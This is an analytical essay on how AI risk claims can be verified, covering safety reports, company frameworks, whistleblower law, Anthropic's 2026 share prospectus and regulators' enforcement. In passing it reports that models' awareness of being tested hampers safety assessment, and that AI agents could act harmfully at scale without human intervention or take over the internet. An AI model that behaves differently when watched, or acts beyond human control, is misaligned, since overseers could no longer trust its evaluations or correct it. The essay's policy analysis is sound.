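The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, is the closest thing AI has to the IPCC. Its first full edition, published in January 2025, drew on about 100 experts and an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries and several international organisations. A synthesis like this helps to settle which systems and harms people are talking about and how good the evidence is. It is less helpful for establishing how likely those harms are. The first edition reported that some experts considered losing control of AI implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. It also made no policy recommendations. Politicians and executives don't have to use the report's definitions, and it relies mostly on published research, which leaves out much of what companies know about unreleased models.

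Companies' own risk reports can include that knowledge. Anthropic published one in August 2026, with some passages redacted. Such reports are most useful when the company has set thresholds in advance, for example by promising extra security for any model that can help a beginner make a biological weapon. Outsiders can compare a conditional promise like this with what happens, which is hard to do with a vague promise to be careful.

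A company can still choose an easy threshold or change it later. OpenAI's April 2025 framework let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The measurements can also fail. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic's October 2026 share prospectus called its release decisions judgement calls and warned that the company might not correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that, in an earlier draft, Anthropic said models' awareness of being tested severely limits its ability to assess their safety.

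Outside evaluators working inside an AI company can check whether it keeps its promises. Admitting them also makes those promises more credible, because a company that meant to break them would risk being caught. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place alongside a bank's employees. He wants them to report incidents and to examine how companies train models as well as the finished products. They could tell a minister whether "we test every model" is true, but they have no special knowledge of what AI will do in 2030. A company can avoid the check by refusing to admit evaluators or by controlling what they publish.

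Employees can reveal what executives say in private, which is the part of Coxon's claim that outsiders could not verify. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened to take away shares that departing staff had already earned if they criticised the company. California's SB 53 now protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but only if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents and they report to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Coxon trained models and posted his warning publicly, so the law might not have protected him. Executives can also avoid exposure by keeping their fears to themselves.

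These remedies apply mainly to companies and would not clarify a claim by Trump, Sacks or Andreessen. Congress could get an independent judgement by asking the intelligence agencies for a public estimate of the risks from AI, which would have to follow ICD 203. Jay Clayton, who runs the administration's Super Intelligence Force, also heads the office that issued that directive.

### What Anthropic told investors

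American law already punishes some misleading claims about AI. A company that sells shares to the public has to file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Investors can sue if the prospectus misstates an important fact or misleads by leaving one out, and the company can be liable even for an honest mistake. To win a fraud case over a claim in an essay or interview, investors generally have to show that the speaker knew the claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

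Anthropic's October 2026 filing shows how the company describes AI risk when errors are expensive. The filing devoted 93 of its 335 pages to things that could go wrong, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News.

| Subject | Amodei's essays | Anthropic's filing |
|---|---|---|
| Agents out of control | A swarm could be capable of taking over the internet in 6 to 12 months and doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" |
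| Reducing the risks | "With the right choices, we can make them very small" | "There can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful" |
| Recursive self-improvement | Companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all" | Could reproduce flaws in later models and outrun efforts to evaluate them |

The filing's warning about agents has no date or damage figure, so it is less useful to a minister than the essay. The sentences about reducing risk don't contradict each other, because a danger can be preventable even if one company can't promise to prevent it. But someone who read only the essay would probably be more confident.

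The biggest difference may be over recursive self-improvement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the filing as Anthropic telling investors that recursive self-improvement is the core of its business plan and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, investors were funding the process that Amodei had said should perhaps not happen at all. Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger.

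The filing does contain one admission legislators should find useful. Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic AI incident might be more than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," could cover, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. This supports the earlier argument that lawsuits alone provide too little incentive to prevent the largest disasters.

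Legal liability made Anthropic mention more risks, but it didn't make the company say how large they are. A company is safer from lawsuits if it lists everything that "could" happen, from losing key staff to the end of humanity. Such lists are standard in share offerings, so investors can easily skip them. The rules demand much more of financial disclosures. SEC staff can ask a company to substantiate its claims, and an amended filing on 2 November put Anthropic's contractual obligations at $895.4 billion, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Investors got no comparable figure for the probability of an existential catastrophe.

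### Exaggerated claims and the fear of being sued

Regulators have mostly pursued companies that exaggerated what their products could already do. In March 2024, the SEC fined the investment adviser Delphia $225,000 for claiming to use AI on clients' data in ways it did not. That September, the Federal Trade Commission took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. An investigator could check both companies' claims by examining their products, but could not do the same for a claim that AI will probably end disease or kill everyone.

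The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC could use the documents and testimony to compare what the companies told customers about safety with what their staff knew. That would test statements about the present, including reassuring ones, but would be a poor way to judge forecasts.

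SB 53 addresses claims about AI risk more directly. It forbids developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about their models' catastrophic risks or how they manage those risks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Neither this law nor the FTC's powers would apply to a president who calls AI risk a hoax or a campaigner who predicts the end of the world, because the First Amendment protects most political speech.

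Stronger penalties might make companies say less. When Anthropic submitted its draft prospectus in June, it published only a short notice under a rule that limits what companies may announce about a planned share sale (Anthropic, 2026). In October, it declined to answer questions about the filing because of "quiet period" restrictions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Anthropic also listed its public positions on AI safety as a business risk because they could lead to investigations or the loss of government contracts, as Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports.

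But the rules on share sales didn't stop Amodei from publishing his September essay while the SEC was reviewing the draft. The effect of liability depends on what speakers could be sued for. If they could be sued whenever a forecast failed, they would stop forecasting or go back to vague words like "soon". An honest speaker could still give a date, without being liable if it proved wrong, under a law that covered only lies about what speakers had seen, done or believed.

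Legislators could protect forecasts that include a probability, a deadline and the assumptions behind them. American securities law already shields some corporate forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, though not those in an initial public offering. A similar shield for precise forecasts about AI would give company lawyers a reason to prefer "5% by the end of 2028" to "could". Speakers could still choose to say nothing, so the shield would work best alongside a duty to publish forecasts. SB 53 doesn't require large developers to estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe in the plans they must publish.
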